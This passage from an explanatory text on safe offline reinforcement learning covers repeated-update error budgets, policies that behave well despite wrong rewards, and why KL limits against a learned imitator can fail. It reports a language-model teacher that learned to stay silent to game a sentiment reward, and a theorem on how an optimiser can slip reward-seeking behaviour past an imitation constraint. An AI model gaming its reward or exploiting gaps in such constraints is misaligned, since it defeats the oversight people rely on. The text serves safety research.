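The permitted failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky samples, not for the chance that the log omits a confounder, the recorded action probabilities are wrong, or the states leave out something relevant. A test at δ = 0.05 can therefore fail far more than 5% of the time, as the test that assumed no change did.

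### Repeated updates

An operator who retrains every month applies the guarantee separately to each update. If each update has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a worse policy, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent updates is at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

The operator can divide the permitted error among the 20 updates, which roughly doubles the data needed per test, as it did with 20 candidate policies. If the number of updates is unknown, the operator can give update k an error rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²k²), because these rates sum to 0.05 over infinitely many updates. The 20th test then needs about three times as much data as a single test at 5%.

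These calculations assume that each test is valid, which usually requires fresh data. SPIN reuses its old test data because using only new data would make the intervals much wider. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes successive tests dependent, but they found the resulting error negligible compared with the error from ignoring change. SPIN also had no violations in the version of the recommender that did not change. This evidence comes from simulations, and the effect could be larger for an operator who searches harder for policies that pass.

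If each update is allowed to perform 0.01 worse than the previous policy, 20 updates can lower performance by 0.2 in total, even if every certificate is correct. Comparing every update with the original baseline prevents this. But once the original controller is out of service, the operator has to estimate how it would perform now from data produced by its successors.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

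So far, safety has depended on a reward that records the right things. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic methods can behave well even when the reward is wrong. They trained about 16,000 policies, many on data in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. The table shows some of the resulting D4RL scores, measured with the true reward.

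| Task and data | Behavior policy | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, negated reward | CQL, true reward | CQL, negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Two-legged walker, half-trained policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 | 81.4 | 14.5 |
| Hopper, earlier training data | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 5.8 |
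| Running robot, half-trained and expert data | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 75.2 | 42.4 |

On the half-trained Hopper data, ATAC did better with no reward information than with the true reward. Its policies stayed upright for almost the full 1,000 steps, while the behavior policy averaged 457.

Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct. A method that is pessimistic enough assigns very low values to anything outside the data, so the policy learns to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible. If every step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, staying upright forever has a value of −100. The policy will still stay upright rather than fall if the method values leaving the data at −200. In the Hopper data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes are also good ones.

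The effect therefore depends on how people collected and prepared the data. On the running robot, all episodes have the same length, and in most cases policies trained on wrong rewards scored at best about as well as imitation. More varied data also weakened the effect, because a policy could stay within the log in many ways, including poor ones. Broad coverage helps a method find a better policy when the reward is right, but makes it more vulnerable to a wrong reward.

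Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which Hopper or the walker fell. If they had kept those transitions, the policy would have had no reason to avoid falling. Removing them gives the algorithm information about what to avoid, much as labeling unsafe states does for a shield. The researchers also chose each method's settings by testing policies in the simulator with the true reward, so the true reward influenced the results.

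The same approach can replace an explicit safety constraint. On 16 tasks in which simulated robots had to avoid hazards, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC met the cost limit in nine tasks, while the best specialized algorithm for each task met it in seven. But in the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC exceeded the limit by factors of 2.8 to 6.0.

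For the heating controller, the survival instinct would help if recording stopped whenever a tenant complained, because the longest records would show comfortable days. It would do harm if the caretaker kept long records only while trying to fix a problem, because a pessimistic controller would tend to stay in the conditions that caused the problem. Li and colleagues warn that pessimistic methods can also preserve social biases in the data, and that changing the rewards may not correct them. If every record shows the caretaker heating one wing less than the other, the controller cannot learn to heat them equally, even if it is rewarded for doing so, because the log contains no examples of equal heating.

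### Staying close to a learned imitator

Many offline methods limit how far a policy may depart from the behavior of the people or programs that produced the log. When the original action probabilities are unknown, the method has to stay close to a learned imitation of that behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitation can fail to prevent behavior that the people being imitated would have avoided.

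They study limits on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy π departs from an imitator β:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ over a of π(a) ln( π(a) / β(a) )

Suppose a heating engineer would never disable a safety valve, but an imitator of the engineer gives that action a probability of 0.001 because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator is very accurate, since the divergence from the engineer to the imitator is only 0.001. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer, who never takes the action. A policy that always disables the valve has a divergence of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the imitator, so a divergence limit of 10 would permit it.

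The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of human behavior, with more weight on shorter programs. For any such explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and predicts reward-seeking from then on. If describing this switch takes Δ extra bits, the second explanation has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The recorded data cannot reduce that ratio, because both explanations predict them equally well. For Δ = 20, reward-seeking gets about one millionth of the weight. An optimizer can then adopt reward-seeking as its actual policy for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural-log units used above.

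More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They also show that limiting total variation distance would work worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the optimizer would increase the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the imitator were perfect.

One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a language model that played a teacher talking to a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With the limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral. Most of the divergence occurred early on, and continuing the silence added little. A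 separate language model judged the original teacher better than this one in 89% of comparisons, and better than the teacher trained with the limit of 10 in 85%.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple, unlikely behavior. It does not test the whole theorem, because the language model is not an ideal imitator and the simplicity of silence does not come from maximizing reward. The training was also online, whereas an offline method may assign such low values to poorly recorded actions that the optimizer would not amplify them. SPIBB prevents amplification by keeping rarely recorded actions at their estimated baseline probabilities. But that estimate gives all actions equal probability in states that never occur in the log, so SPIBB might still disable the valve in a new emergency.

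Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted person. If three models give the valve action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.05, the imitator uses 0, and no policy with a finite divergence from it can take the action. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy is at least as close to the trusted person as it is to the imitator. The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator for a large system.

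### The case for a relative guarantee

Defenders of baseline comparisons can reply that absolute safety is much harder to specify and test. Satija and colleagues note that ordinary constrained reinforcement learning assumes the user knows the right limit for each harm in advance. With a baseline, the user can take those limits from its record. If the baseline produced the log, the log also necessarily covers the baseline's behavior, whereas a guarantee relative to the best possible policy depends on coverage that the operator cannot check.

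The reply is strongest when people already trust the existing system and know its faults. A hospital that has used one dosing protocol for years can ask whether a change would add risk without first proving that the protocol is safe. If the evidence for the change is too weak, the hospital keeps its protocol. The guarantee then limits the risk of making a change, and separate bounds can extend it to each harm the hospital records.

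Doing no worse than the baseline is weaker evidence of safety when a task has no trusted existing policy. If an operator runs a new kind of heat pump with arbitrary settings for its first winter, those settings are a baseline only in the formal sense, and showing that a learned controller performs no worse would be little evidence that it is safe.
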